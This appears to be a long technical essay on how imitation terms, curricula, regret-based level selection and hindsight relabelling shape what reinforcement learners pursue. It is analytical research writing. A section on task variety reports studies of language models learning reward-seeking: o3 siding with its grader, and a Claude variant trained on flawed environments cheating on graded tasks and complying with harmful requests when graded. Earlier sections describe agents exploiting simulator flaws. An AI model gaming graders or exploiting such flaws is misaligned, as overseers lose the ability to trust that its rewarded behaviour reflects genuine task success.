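| By a person, stopping short of the cube | 17% | 0% | 83–100% |

The figures are success rates after retraining, given as a range where two versions of the method differed. A learner with no demonstrations reached 100 per cent, so the lasting loss made most learners fail a problem that was easy without it. The filter helped little, perhaps because it depends on an accurate value function.

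The methods ranked differently in another scene, where a tall box blocked the way. The learner with the lasting imitation loss reached 100 per cent, while the separate copying policy and the learner without demonstrations both reached 17 per cent. These experiments reward the arm for getting closer to the cube, and going round a tall box may require moving away from it first. If so, a steady pull towards the demonstrated route would help where the reward favours the wrong direction. However, Sun and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the loss, because their learners with an imitation loss also used the recordings to train their value functions.

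Continuing to imitate a teacher throughout training is more attractive when the teacher is good. In *SUGARv2* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot first copied a teacher policy and then continued with reinforcement learning. It did better on all five tasks when it kept copying the teacher than when it stopped. But the comparison used a fixed amount of training, and the reinforcement learning also relied on reference motions, so the result doesn't show whether the robot that stopped copying would eventually have caught up or found a better method.

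Help can also fade as the learner progresses. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system intervened automatically during training, but less often as the robot improved. By the end, the robot succeeded without intervention. The paper interprets the decline as a sign that the policy was growing closer to the demonstration. A designer would want that if the demonstration is good, but it doesn't show whether the robot could have found another method.

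### Copying the wrong cause

A learner can also copy a demonstrator's actions but base them on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained to copy the driver may learn to brake when the light is on.

This rule fits the recordings very well. If the driver brakes for fifty frames at a time, the light is on for all but the first, so the rule gets 49 of the 50 right and wrongly predicts braking for one frame afterward. But the frame it misses is the one in which the driver noticed the pedestrian. When the network drives, the light is off, so the network never starts to brake. If the designer covers the dashboard, the network has to use the view of the road to predict braking.

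De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. This made the clones perform worse. In *Pong*, the clone given the previous action predicted the demonstrator's moves more accurately on new recordings but scored lower when it played. The paper also reproduces results from a driving simulator in which some clones were given the car's past positions.

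| What the clone could see | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current view and past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Current view only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A designer who checked only the prediction error would have chosen the worse driver. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of this failure, in which a cloned policy that sees recent observations repeats its last action.

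Rewards can help find the right cause. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs. They then ran it with different subsets and used the returns to estimate which inputs were the right causes. A policy that waits for the brake light before braking crashes, so its return is low.

This works only if the wrong cause leads to lower returns in training. If every coin in CoinRun were at the right-hand end, it would not correct a clone that had learned to run to the right from a player who was going for the coin.

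### The agent that followed a bad partner

In Shah and colleagues' main example of goal misgeneralization, the demonstrator was part of the agent's environment. The agent moved around a three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random with every attempt. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one, and it could see the reward it had just received.

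In some training attempts, an expert controlled by a program visited the spheres in the right order. The agent could avoid a lot of trial and error by watching it. The expert sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the order. It learned to do both, and when an expert was present, it usually visited the spheres in the right order on its first try.

The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following this partner despite repeated penalties, rather than looking for the right order itself. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

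The agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles, so it had not lost its abilities. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That failure was much less harmful than competently following the wrong partner.

The reward did not cause this, since the agent earned nothing for being near its partner and the rewards and penalties for the spheres were correct throughout. Training included an extra loss for predicting the partner's position, which may have encouraged the agent to attend to it. But the partner was never wrong during training, so following it and visiting the spheres in the right order led to the same behaviour whenever a partner was there. The agent's original developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that it would learn whom to follow.

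The case is stronger evidence than most because nobody designed it to produce the failure. It also shows that no longer using the recordings isn't always enough. This agent had learned to rely on demonstrators and kept doing so as long as one was in view.

### One-off starts and lasting terms

The four questions have different answers for a cloned start and for an imitation term that stays in the loss.

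| Question | Cloned start | Lasting imitation term |
|---|---|---|
| Does the set of best policies stay the same? | Yes | Not in general, unless the demonstrator was already acting in the best way |
| Can the learner collect the help instead of doing the task? | No | Not as reward, but it can lower its loss by copying at the expense of its return |
| Can it recover from a bad demonstration? | Yes, if it still explores and trains for long enough | Often not, while the term keeps its weight |
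| Can it learn the wrong goal from a correct reward? | Yes, if copying the wrong cause costs nothing in training | Yes, and the term may also resist correction |

An imitation term that fades during training acts like a permanent one at first and later more like starting from a cloned policy. The right fading speed is hard to know in advance. If the term fades too quickly, the learner may forget skills it hasn't yet needed. If training ends before the term has faded, training still favors copying the demonstrations when it stops.

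Demonstrations do more than speed up learning, since on tasks like the diamond pickaxe they can determine whether the learner acquires anything useful. It is less certain whether they also have a lasting influence on which of several successful policies it acquires, because most experiments measure success on the training task and stop at a fixed number of steps.

A better experiment would use a game in which the demonstrator takes a needlessly long route and always turns at a red sign that has nothing to do with the goal. One group of learners would clone the demonstrations before reinforcement learning, a second would train with an imitation term that fades over time, and a third with one that stays fixed. A control group would start its attempts from states in the recordings but never see the demonstrator's actions, so it would get the same help reaching distant parts of the game.

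All the groups would train until they succeeded equally often, and then for ten times as long. The researchers would check which route each group took and what it did on new levels with the sign moved. If the cloned group's differences from the control group disappeared with further training, the demonstrations would only have saved time. The long route should disappear because it lowers the return, but the habit of turning at the sign may well remain unless the sign also moves in some of the training levels.

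## Curricula: does changing the tasks and starting points leave the target alone?

A designer can start a learner's attempts from states in a recording, which can help even if the learner never copies the recorded actions. Curricula like this can still change what the learner pursues, although they seem the safest way to supply prior knowledge because they add nothing to the reward and no imitation term to the loss. They change which situations the learner practises, and in CoinRun the position of the coin in the training levels was enough to change what the learner pursued.

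### Four ways to arrange practice

The designer can begin with an easier version of the task. In the key-and-door grid, this might mean leaving the door unlocked at first or using a smaller grid. (Skinner's shaping of the pigeon went further, because it changed what earned food.)

With reverse starting points, the task stays the same, but early attempts begin right beside the goal and later ones begin further back.

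An algorithm can also choose the settings. It generates many levels of a game, estimates how much the learner could still improve on each, and trains the learner on the levels with the highest estimates.

In self-play, the learner plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way.

### Starting beside the goal

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, give a procedure for reverse starting points that needs only one recording:

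1. Record a successful attempt and save the complete state of the game at every step.
2. Start the learner's attempts from saved states near the end.
3. Train it by ordinary reinforcement learning on the task's own reward.
4. When at least 20 per cent of attempts score as well as the demonstrator did from the same point, move the starting point a little earlier.
5. Continue until attempts start at the beginning, where the learner no longer needs the recording.

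If the learner has a memory, the program first replays a few of the demonstrator's recorded moves to fill it, but the learner never trains on those moves.

Starting a learner near the goal and gradually moving the start back can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose again that only one sequence of ten moves leads to the goal, with four choices at each move. A learner that starts one move away finds the right move in about four attempts. If it remembers that move, it has only one new move to find when it starts two moves away, which takes about another four attempts. Continuing this way, it learns the whole route in about 40 attempts, or 220 moves, compared with about a million attempts and ten million moves if it always starts ten moves away.

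For a route of twenty moves, the totals are about 80 attempts and 840 moves. Doubling the length of the route doubles the number of attempts and roughly quadruples the number of moves. This may explain why OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post about the same work, describes the training time as linear in the length of the route, while the paper describes it as quadratic. Salimans and Chen counted steps in a simple test where one of two actions moves the learner along a cliff and the other drops it off, and found that the number of steps grew quadratically.

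The procedure depends on being able to put the learner into any saved state. A game emulator can do this easily, but a robot usually can't return to the state it was in just before it dropped a cup.

### When the best policy stays the best

Suppose a designer changes only where attempts start. The learner's average return in training is then

average return = share₁ × V(s₁) + share₂ × V(s₂) + …

Here V(s) is the return the policy earns from starting point s, and each share is the fraction of attempts that start there. The best action in a state depends only on what can happen next, so a policy that can choose separately in every state can make all the V's as large as possible at once. Changing the shares doesn't affect which policy does this, as long as none falls to zero.

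This argument holds only if the reward and the dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to) stay the same. The learner must also keep visiting every state that matters, and there must be no limit on what its policy can represent.

An easier version of the task often breaks the condition on dynamics. If the door is unlocked, the best policy is to ignore the key and walk through. Once the designer locks the door, the learner has to unlearn this habit, much as it would correct a bad starting guess. Habits that don't reduce the reward in the real task may last longer, like the preferences that Brown and Young's learners kept from their first stage of training.

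Self-play continually changes the dynamics, because the opponent is part of the learner's environment. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best reply to an opponent that usually plays rock, but it loses if the opponent switches to scissors. A policy that beats its training partners may therefore do badly against an opponent it hasn't trained against.

### A fork and a hidden key

The condition on what the policy can represent is easy to overlook. Suppose the learner stands at a fork with the key to the left and the locked door to the right. It has no memory and can't see whether it's carrying the key, so it must turn right with the same probability, p, whether or not it has the key.

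Turning right with the key reaches the goal and earns 1. Any other turn brings the learner back to the fork, and the delay multiplies its future return by 0.9. If it turned left, it now has the key. Writing V₁ for the return from the fork with the key and V₀ for the return without it,

V₁ = p + 0.9 × (1 − p) × V₁

V₀ = 0.9 × (1 − p) × V₁ + 0.9 × p × V₀

In the real task, every attempt starts without the key, but a curriculum with starting points near the goal includes many attempts that start with it. For different mixtures, the table gives the value of p that maximises the average return and the return of that policy in the real task.

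| Attempts that start with the key | Best probability of turning right | Return in the real task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 61% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The reward is the same in every row. More practice with the key favours turning right, and in the last row the learner never fetches the key. A learner that could see the key would earn 0.9 in the real task with any of the first three mixtures, because it could turn left without the key and right with it. In the last row, it would have no experience of the fork without the key, so it might not know to fetch the key.

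A reverse curriculum begins at the bottom of this table and ends at the top, so enough training from the real start should bring the probability back to 50 per cent. But a learner that has stopped turning left altogether won't find out that it should. Neural networks can have a milder version of this problem even when their inputs include everything relevant, because they use the same weights in every situation, so training in one can change their behaviour in another.

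### Montezuma's Revenge from one recording

In 2018, Salimans and Chen used their procedure on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They described themselves as novices at the game and recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The demonstration scored 71,500 points, less than a tenth of the scores expert players had reported without such tools.

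Their agent scored 74,500, the highest published result for a learning program at the time. An agent trained to reach the same states as players in YouTube videos had scored 41,098, and DQfD, which copies demonstrations and replays them, had scored 4,739.6. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames of play. It required too much computation to repeat often enough to measure the method's reliability, and OpenAI reported that some runs failed.

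Moving the starting point according to the agent's success was crucial. Salimans and Chen got little from starting at recorded states without gradually moving backwards, and a schedule fixed in advance didn't give good results on a task this hard. They also had to tune the randomness of the agent's actions carefully, because the agent made too many mistakes to finish the game if its actions were too random and stopped trying alternatives if they weren't random enough. They found no settings that worked for the full curriculum on *Gravitar* or *Pitfall*.

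The agent's play was also rather fragile. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. Starting attempts from one recording gives a learner little practice in situations far from it, although Salimans and Chen noted that repeated actions also hurt human players, if less severely.

The paper and the notes published with its code, OpenAI's *atari reset*, differ on how one of the agent's tricks works. According to the notes, the agent exploits a flaw in the emulator to make a key reappear. The paper describes the key's return after enough time has passed as a feature of the game that its authors hadn't known about. The difference matters because using an obscure rule of the game is just good play, while exploiting an emulator bug could be specification gaming. The paper's account is more specific about how the key returns, so the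 trick is at best weak evidence of specification gaming. It does show that the agent could depart from its demonstrators' method, since they couldn't have taught it a trick they didn't know.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a clearer case. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) put two teams in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 at each step when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using a box or a ramp.

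The teams trained against each other for hundreds of millions of games. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand. The seekers then learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the floor. Some hiders used faults in the physics to force the ramps out of the play area.

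The researchers did add one penalty to the reward, for leaving the play area. Without it, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running. This penalty limited where the game took place without hinting at how to win, and the seekers learned to ride boxes without any bonus for progress. Keeping hints out of the reward therefore prevents agents from exploiting the hints, but they can still exploit flaws in the simulator or the task. Self-play may even make these flaws easier to find, because any trick that beats the current opponent immediately earns more reward.

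### Choosing levels to expose a wrong goal

The choice of levels can also correct a wrong goal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates why with a toy experiment in which the reward depended on the quality of an action. Actions also had a second trait that never affected the reward, but it became more common when it was correlated with good quality and less common when it was correlated with poor quality. Similarly, in a maze where the cheese is always in the corner, going to the corner is perfectly correlated with reward, and moving the cheese breaks that correlation.

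A designer may not know in advance which connection to break. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an algorithm look for the right levels by measuring regret:

regret on a level = best possible return on that level − the learner's return

Choosing the levels with the lowest scores wouldn't work as well, because it would favour mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Regret is zero in those mazes, since no policy could do better.

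Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels, and reaching it earns 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce this mouse. If an algorithm instead picks the levels where the mouse has the highest regret, it can fill training with mazes where the corner is empty, and the mouse's average loss can approach 1.

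Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that gets close to the best average return can still produce the wrong goal if the levels that expose it are rare enough. They also prove that getting close to the smallest possible worst-case regret prevents this, because the loss then stays small on every mixture of the available levels. The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels too.

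They tested the idea in three maze games. The table gives the share of revealing levels that a learner needed when training levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture.

| Game | Wrong goal | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

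In the corner game, every regret-based method tested trained the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels were revealing. The strongest method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes small changes to them to produce more. When given exact regret values, it avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Exact figures require a program that can calculate the best possible return on every maze. The designer's knowledge of how to solve the task therefore enters through the choice of levels, without changing the reward. When no such program exists, ACCEL estimates the best possible return on a level from the learner's best return there so far. In the keys-and-chests game, training with these estimates worked less well than training on random levels. High returns are hard to get by chance when there are few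 chests, so the estimates were too low, and the learner appeared to have little left to gain on the levels it needed.

An algorithm also can't select a kind of level that never appears. When the original mixture had no revealing levels, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal only if its changes could create them, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner.

Choosing levels by regret can also change the target. A policy with no limits can have zero regret on every level, which also gives it the best average return. A limited policy has to compromise between levels, and the compromise that minimises its worst regret may not maximise its average return. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, that once the learner can't reduce its worst regret any further, the algorithm keeps choosing the levels with that regret,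 and learning on other levels stops. This could happen with the hidden-key fork, where a player who can see the key earns 0.9 from the real start and the limited learner earns at most 0.74, so a regret of 0.16 remains however long it practises. Beukman and colleagues propose a refined method that continues to improve the policy on other levels.

### Whether variety favours seeking reward

Varying the levels more can remove the connection between a corner and a reward, but every training level still has a reward. *Physics of RL* uses this to argue that variety may encourage learners to seek reward itself. It builds on Redwood Research's idea that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that training selects.

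The toy model divides a language model's attempts into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it uses a task-specific skill. Either approach can eventually earn full reward, and learning on one task partly carries over to others. Suppose a learner makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 tasks. A skill that works on only one task can be practiced in at most 100 attempts, while reasoning about how to get reward can benefit from all 10,000. This advantage disappears when there is only one task.

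In the model's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if there were enough different tasks. The rarer it was at the start, the more tasks were required. This result assumes that reasoning about reward initially gives better results on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that learning the ordinary skills for a task doesn't improve a learner's reward-seeking attempts, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

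Readers also objected that many useful abilities unrelated to seeking reward, such as arithmetic, carry over between tasks too. Varied tasks might therefore mostly favour general competence. Reward-seeking may also be hard to learn if it works only when the learner has the skills specific to the task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

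Simple equations of this kind can work on real models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation that predicts how a behaviour will spread, given how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. This comparison tested how well a starting model and a reward predict later behaviour, but not what happens when the number of tasks grows.

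The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. o3 sided more with its grader later in training, which supports the worry, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, ran the same test on Olmo 3, an open language model, and didn't find the effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments it could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve grading or hacking. It did comply with some harmful requests when it could see a grader and was told in the prompt that it would be graded. This looks like a habit tied to grading, but the tasks were deliberately flawed, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their flaws from the effect of their variety.

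### Separating the two effects

The maze results don't count against this argument, because a small network that sees only a maze can't reason about a grader. As *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* points out, training can't make a trait more common if no action ever displays it. Choosing levels by regret wouldn't remove reward-seeking from a more capable learner. A policy that skilfully pursues reward has no regret on any training level, so the algorithm won't favor levels that would expose it.

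An experiment would have to vary the number of kinds of task separately from how clearly the tasks reveal a wrong goal. Language models could train on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total number of attempts. In most tasks, an irrelevant cue, such as the position of a file, would point to the right answer. The cue would mislead in 0, 1 or 10 per cent of tasks, depending on the group. All the models would start with the same small tendency to reason about grading, and the researchers would compare them once they earned equal reward.

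They would then test whether each model follows the cue when it misleads, and whom it sides with when it believes its grader and its user want different things. If more kinds of task made models side with the grader more often, whatever the share of misleading cues, the worry about variety would be justified. If only the misleading cues made a difference, by reducing reliance on the cue, designers could safely add variety to remove wrong goals. If both effects appeared, a few well-chosen revealing tasks would be better than a large increase in variety, and designers would still need a way to detect reward-seeking models that doesn't rely on the training reward.

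## Hindsight relabelling: are failures safe to reuse as successes?

Hindsight relabelling changes the learner's record of past attempts, counting each failure as a success at reaching whatever outcome the learner did reach. This is mostly safe when the same actions always lead to the same outcome. When outcomes depend partly on chance, it can teach the learner to choose risky actions that succeed only by luck.

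### Policies that take a goal as input

Relabelling requires a learner that can pursue more than one goal. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as input along with the state, so it can choose different actions in the same state for different goals. The value function takes the goal too, so Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g). All goals can share one reward rule, such as −1 for each step until the learner meets the goal and 0 once it has.

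Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, proposed relabelling for learners of this kind. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary learner finds out only that the shot failed, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a goal and let the learner attempt it.
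2. Store each move in the replay memory with that goal and the reward.
3. Store extra copies of the move, replacing the goal in each copy with an outcome the learner reached later in the same attempt.
4. Recompute the reward in each copy by checking whether the move achieved the new goal.
5. Train the value function on a random mixture of originals and copies.

The learner chose the copied actions while pursuing a different goal, so the last step needs an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

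If a walk in the grid ends in the wrong corner after ten moves, all ten earn −1 under the original goal. If that corner is relabelled as the goal, the last move earns 0, and Q-learning can carry its higher value back to the earlier moves.

The designer supplies two pieces of knowledge here. The first is that the goal influences what the learner does but not how the world responds, so one attempt carries information about many goals. The second is how to check success for any of those goals. Neither indicates which route to take.

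### Flipping bits and moving boxes

In the simplest test, each action flipped one bit in a row, and the learner had to match a random target row. Deep Q-learning alone solved this for up to 13 bits (8,192 possible rows). With relabelling, it solved the task for 50 bits (about a million billion possible rows).

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the learner solved none of these tasks. A bonus for reaching rarely visited states helped a little, but only with sliding. With relabelling, the learner solved all three almost perfectly. The lifting result also relied on starting half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper, though the researchers later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

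Four or eight relabelled copies of each move worked best. With more than eight, performance fell because too few records still had their original goals. Relabelling also helped when the designer cared about only one goal, although even then training on several goals was faster. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after further training with small errors added to the box's position.

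### Sparse rewards against shaped ones

The paper's most relevant experiment for designers replaced the sparse reward with rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. Some penalised the distance itself and others rewarded reducing it. The learner failed at all three tasks under every one of these rewards, with or without relabelling.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons. The distance rewards differ from the criterion for success, which is whether the object ends up close enough to the target. These rewards also punish clumsy attempts, and in some runs the learner stopped touching the box.

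For example, suppose the box is 20 centimetres from its target, and a beginner's push is equally likely to move it 10 centimetres closer or 10 centimetres further away. If the penalty is the squared distance in metres, leaving the box alone brings a penalty of 0.04 per step. A push leads to a penalty of 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05, so a learner that can't yet aim does better by not pushing. The sparse reward is −1 in every case, so it doesn't penalise pushing any more than leaving the box alone.

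This is good evidence that simple distance rewards can do worse than none, but it doesn't test potential-based shaping. The distance rewards replaced the task's reward, whereas potential-based shaping adds to it. The researchers also accept that a suitable shaped reward exists for every problem, but they doubt that finding it is always easier than programming the robot directly.

### How luck gets into the records

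Suppose a learner earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal G and can try to reach it in two ways. A sure route takes about twelve moves, so it is worth about 0.3 after discounting. A gamble takes one move and reaches G 10 per cent of the time, so it is worth 0.1.

The learner tries the gamble 100 times, always aiming at G, and stores four relabelled copies of each attempt.

| Outcome | Attempts | Original records for G | Relabelled records for G |
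|---|---|---|---|
| Reached G | 10 | 10 successes | 40 successes |
| Ended elsewhere | 90 | 90 failures | None |

The 90 misses also produce copies, but those count as successes at other goals. The records for G therefore contain 50 successes and 90 failures. If p is the true chance of success and k is the number of copies,

estimated success = p × (1 + k) / (1 + p × k) = 0.1 × 5 / (1 + 0.1 × 4), or about 0.36

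The sure route always succeeds, so relabelling leaves its value at 0.3, and the learner wrongly prefers the gamble. With eight copies, the gamble's estimated value rises to 0.5. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

The error can be much larger when the learner practises many goals. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) construct a counterexample by adding a "freeze" action that sends the agent to a random state and holds it there permanently. They prove that relabelling overestimates this action's value for every goal, and in their experiments the learner always chose it.

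A grid of 100 squares illustrates the size of the error. Suppose the learner freezes itself 10,000 times, aiming equally often at each square, and each attempt is a single move. It aims at square G 100 times and lands there once. But about 100 of all its attempts land on G, whatever their aim, and storing four relabelled copies of each adds 400 successes. The records for G now contain 401 successes out of 500, or about 80 per cent, when the true chance is 1 per cent.

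### When nothing is left to chance

Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabelling is unbiased in deterministic environments, where the state and action determine what happens next. The proof assumes that every goal is reachable from every starting state. The formula for the gamble suggests why determinism helps. If p is 0 or 1, the estimate equals p however many copies there are, because luck plays no part in the outcome and selecting attempts by outcome therefore can't favour lucky ones.

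This covers many simulated robot tasks, which may be why relabelling works so well on them. The guarantee is weaker for physical robots, because their wheels slip and people walk past them.

Blier and Ollivier's own algorithms avoid the bias even in random environments. They learned good policies in the environment with the freeze action, where relabelling failed. However, they couldn't learn to push a box with a simulated arm, a task that relabelling could learn.

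### Giving failures their proper weight

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as survivorship bias. If a random event stops a robot from reaching a goal, relabelling never selects that goal for that attempt, so the event looks rarer than it is. *USHER* keeps relabelling and corrects for this bias by giving some records more weight than others.

The same idea repairs the gamble. Each record for G gets the weight

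weight = share of all records that have goal G / share that have goal G among records with the same outcome

Of the gamble's 500 records, 140 have G as their goal, a share of 0.28. All the records of attempts that reached G have G as their goal, so successes get a weight of 0.28/1, or 0.28. Of the 450 records of attempts that missed G, 90 have it as their goal, a share of 0.2, so failures get a weight of 0.28/0.2, or 1.4. The 50 successes now count as 14 and the 90 failures as 126, which brings the estimate back to 14/140, or 0.1.

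A real learner can't count outcomes this neatly, so USHER trains a network to estimate which goals are likely to follow each action. It also mixes in some randomly chosen goals so that it has failures to weight more heavily.

| Task | Ordinary relabelling | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Grid where the short path risks disabling the robot | Takes the short path | Takes the long, safe path |
| Car at a traffic light | Runs the red light | Waits |
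| Throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
| Simulated wheeled robot whose short route may be blocked | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Physical version of the wheeled robot | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The physical trial is too small to show much, but the simulated results are fairly convincing. USHER did as well as ordinary relabelling on deterministic arm tasks, though it needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update. Its proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task broke this assumption, because the wind stayed the same throughout each attempt, but USHER still did better there.

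An earlier remedy, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), does change the reward, making rewards in relabelled records larger than rewards in real ones. Lanka and Wu compare the problem to hindsight bias, people's tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Their learners needed less practice on two simulated tasks, but larger relabelled rewards wouldn't fix the gamble. Doubling them raises the gamble's estimated value and the sure route's by the same 80 per cent, so the learner still gambles.

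### The box that nobody touched

A relabelled record can be misleading even when luck plays no part. If a robot arm misses the box, the box ends where it began, and relabelling records a successful attempt to put it there. Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, point out that this makes whatever the arm did look like a good action. They also imagine the bit-flipping task with an extra action that changes nothing and ends the attempt. Relabelling would count that action as a success every time.

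These records are true in a narrow sense, since doing nothing achieves the goal of leaving things as they are. They probably cause problems when a neural network generalises from them to goals that require moving something. Manela and Biess filter out any copy whose new goal was already met before the action.

### Goals that leave something out

Relabelling also requires the designer to be able to tell which goal the learner achieved from the state it reached. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a known function gives the one goal that each state achieves. A box's position fits these assumptions easily, but an instruction to walk past the sofa and turn left doesn't, because the final position doesn't reveal the route. For agents that follow such directions, *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic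 Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) uses an image-interpreting model to write a new instruction that describes the whole path.

Side effects are harder to handle. Suppose a robot carrying a cup to the sink knocks over a vase and leaves the cup on the table. Relabelling records a successful delivery to the table and leaves out the vase. If the reward never accounted for vases, relabelling repeats that omission. If the reward includes a breakage penalty, the designer has to recompute it in every relabelled copy. The worst case is when a person marked the attempt as a failure because of the vase, since the new label removes that objection.

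*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does something similar on purpose when training language models. It takes answers that break some of an instruction's constraints, deletes those constraints from the instruction, and rewards the answers as successes. Suppose a user asks for a short reply that doesn't mention a customer's name, and the model writes a short reply that includes it. The new instruction asks only for a short reply, so the model earns full reward despite including the name. This seems harmless for a rule about formatting. But the model may learn to follow a rule only when told, even if users would want it followed when they forget to mention it. The method also keeps the original instruction with its failing answer, which at least teaches the model to obey the rule when someone states it.

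### Robots and language-model agents

Relabelling a robot's attempts used to require exact measurements of where objects ended up. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead used a model to write, from videos of failed attempts, the instruction that each attempt did satisfy. A physical robot told to put a green container in a bowl often picked up a roll of tape, so the new instruction might be to move the tape to the bowl. After 160 attempts, the robot's success rate on the original task had risen from zero to 56 per cent, compared with a rise from zero to 22 per cent for the same training without relabelling.

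Xu and colleagues measured a bias that came from changing the instruction, not from luck. A robot told to move the tape might have chosen different actions from one told to move the container. An exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probabilities under the two instructions and multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. The typical product was about two trillionths, too small to be useful, so the researchers correct one step at a time and accept a small error.

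Their method may also reduce the bias from luck, because it scores a whole group of attempts against the new instruction. Suppose eight attempts all take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a particular outcome, and the model writes the instruction from one that reached it. The other seven still succeed 10 per cent of the time on average, so the expected success rate for the group is about 21 per cent. That is about twice the true rate, but much closer to it than the 100 per cent from counting only the attempt that worked.

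For language models that only write text, randomness in the environment matters less. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) replaces the target number in a problem with the number the model's working produced, and the same working will always give that number.

Agents that use websites and online tools have no such assurance. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) relabelled failed runs and trained models to imitate them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 26.5 per cent of new web tasks, compared with 17.8 per cent when trained on successful runs alone. Human checkers found that 5.9 per cent of the labels were false when one model had approved them, and 2.9 per cent when a second model also had to agree. But even a correct label can describe a run that succeeded by luck. In one of Ding's two test sets, a quarter of the failures were tool errors, which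 Ding links to unreliable remote services. Some of the successes there may therefore have been lucky too.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) goes further by using a language model to write out how the agent could have reached other goals. Some of these successful trajectories never happened, so they depend on the model's understanding of the environment.

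Repeating the relabelled attempts would directly test whether they succeeded by luck. If an attempt had only a 10 per cent chance of success, about nine in ten repeats would fail. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) already reruns each relabelled task with its computer-use agents, but to collect varied experience rather than to measure luck.

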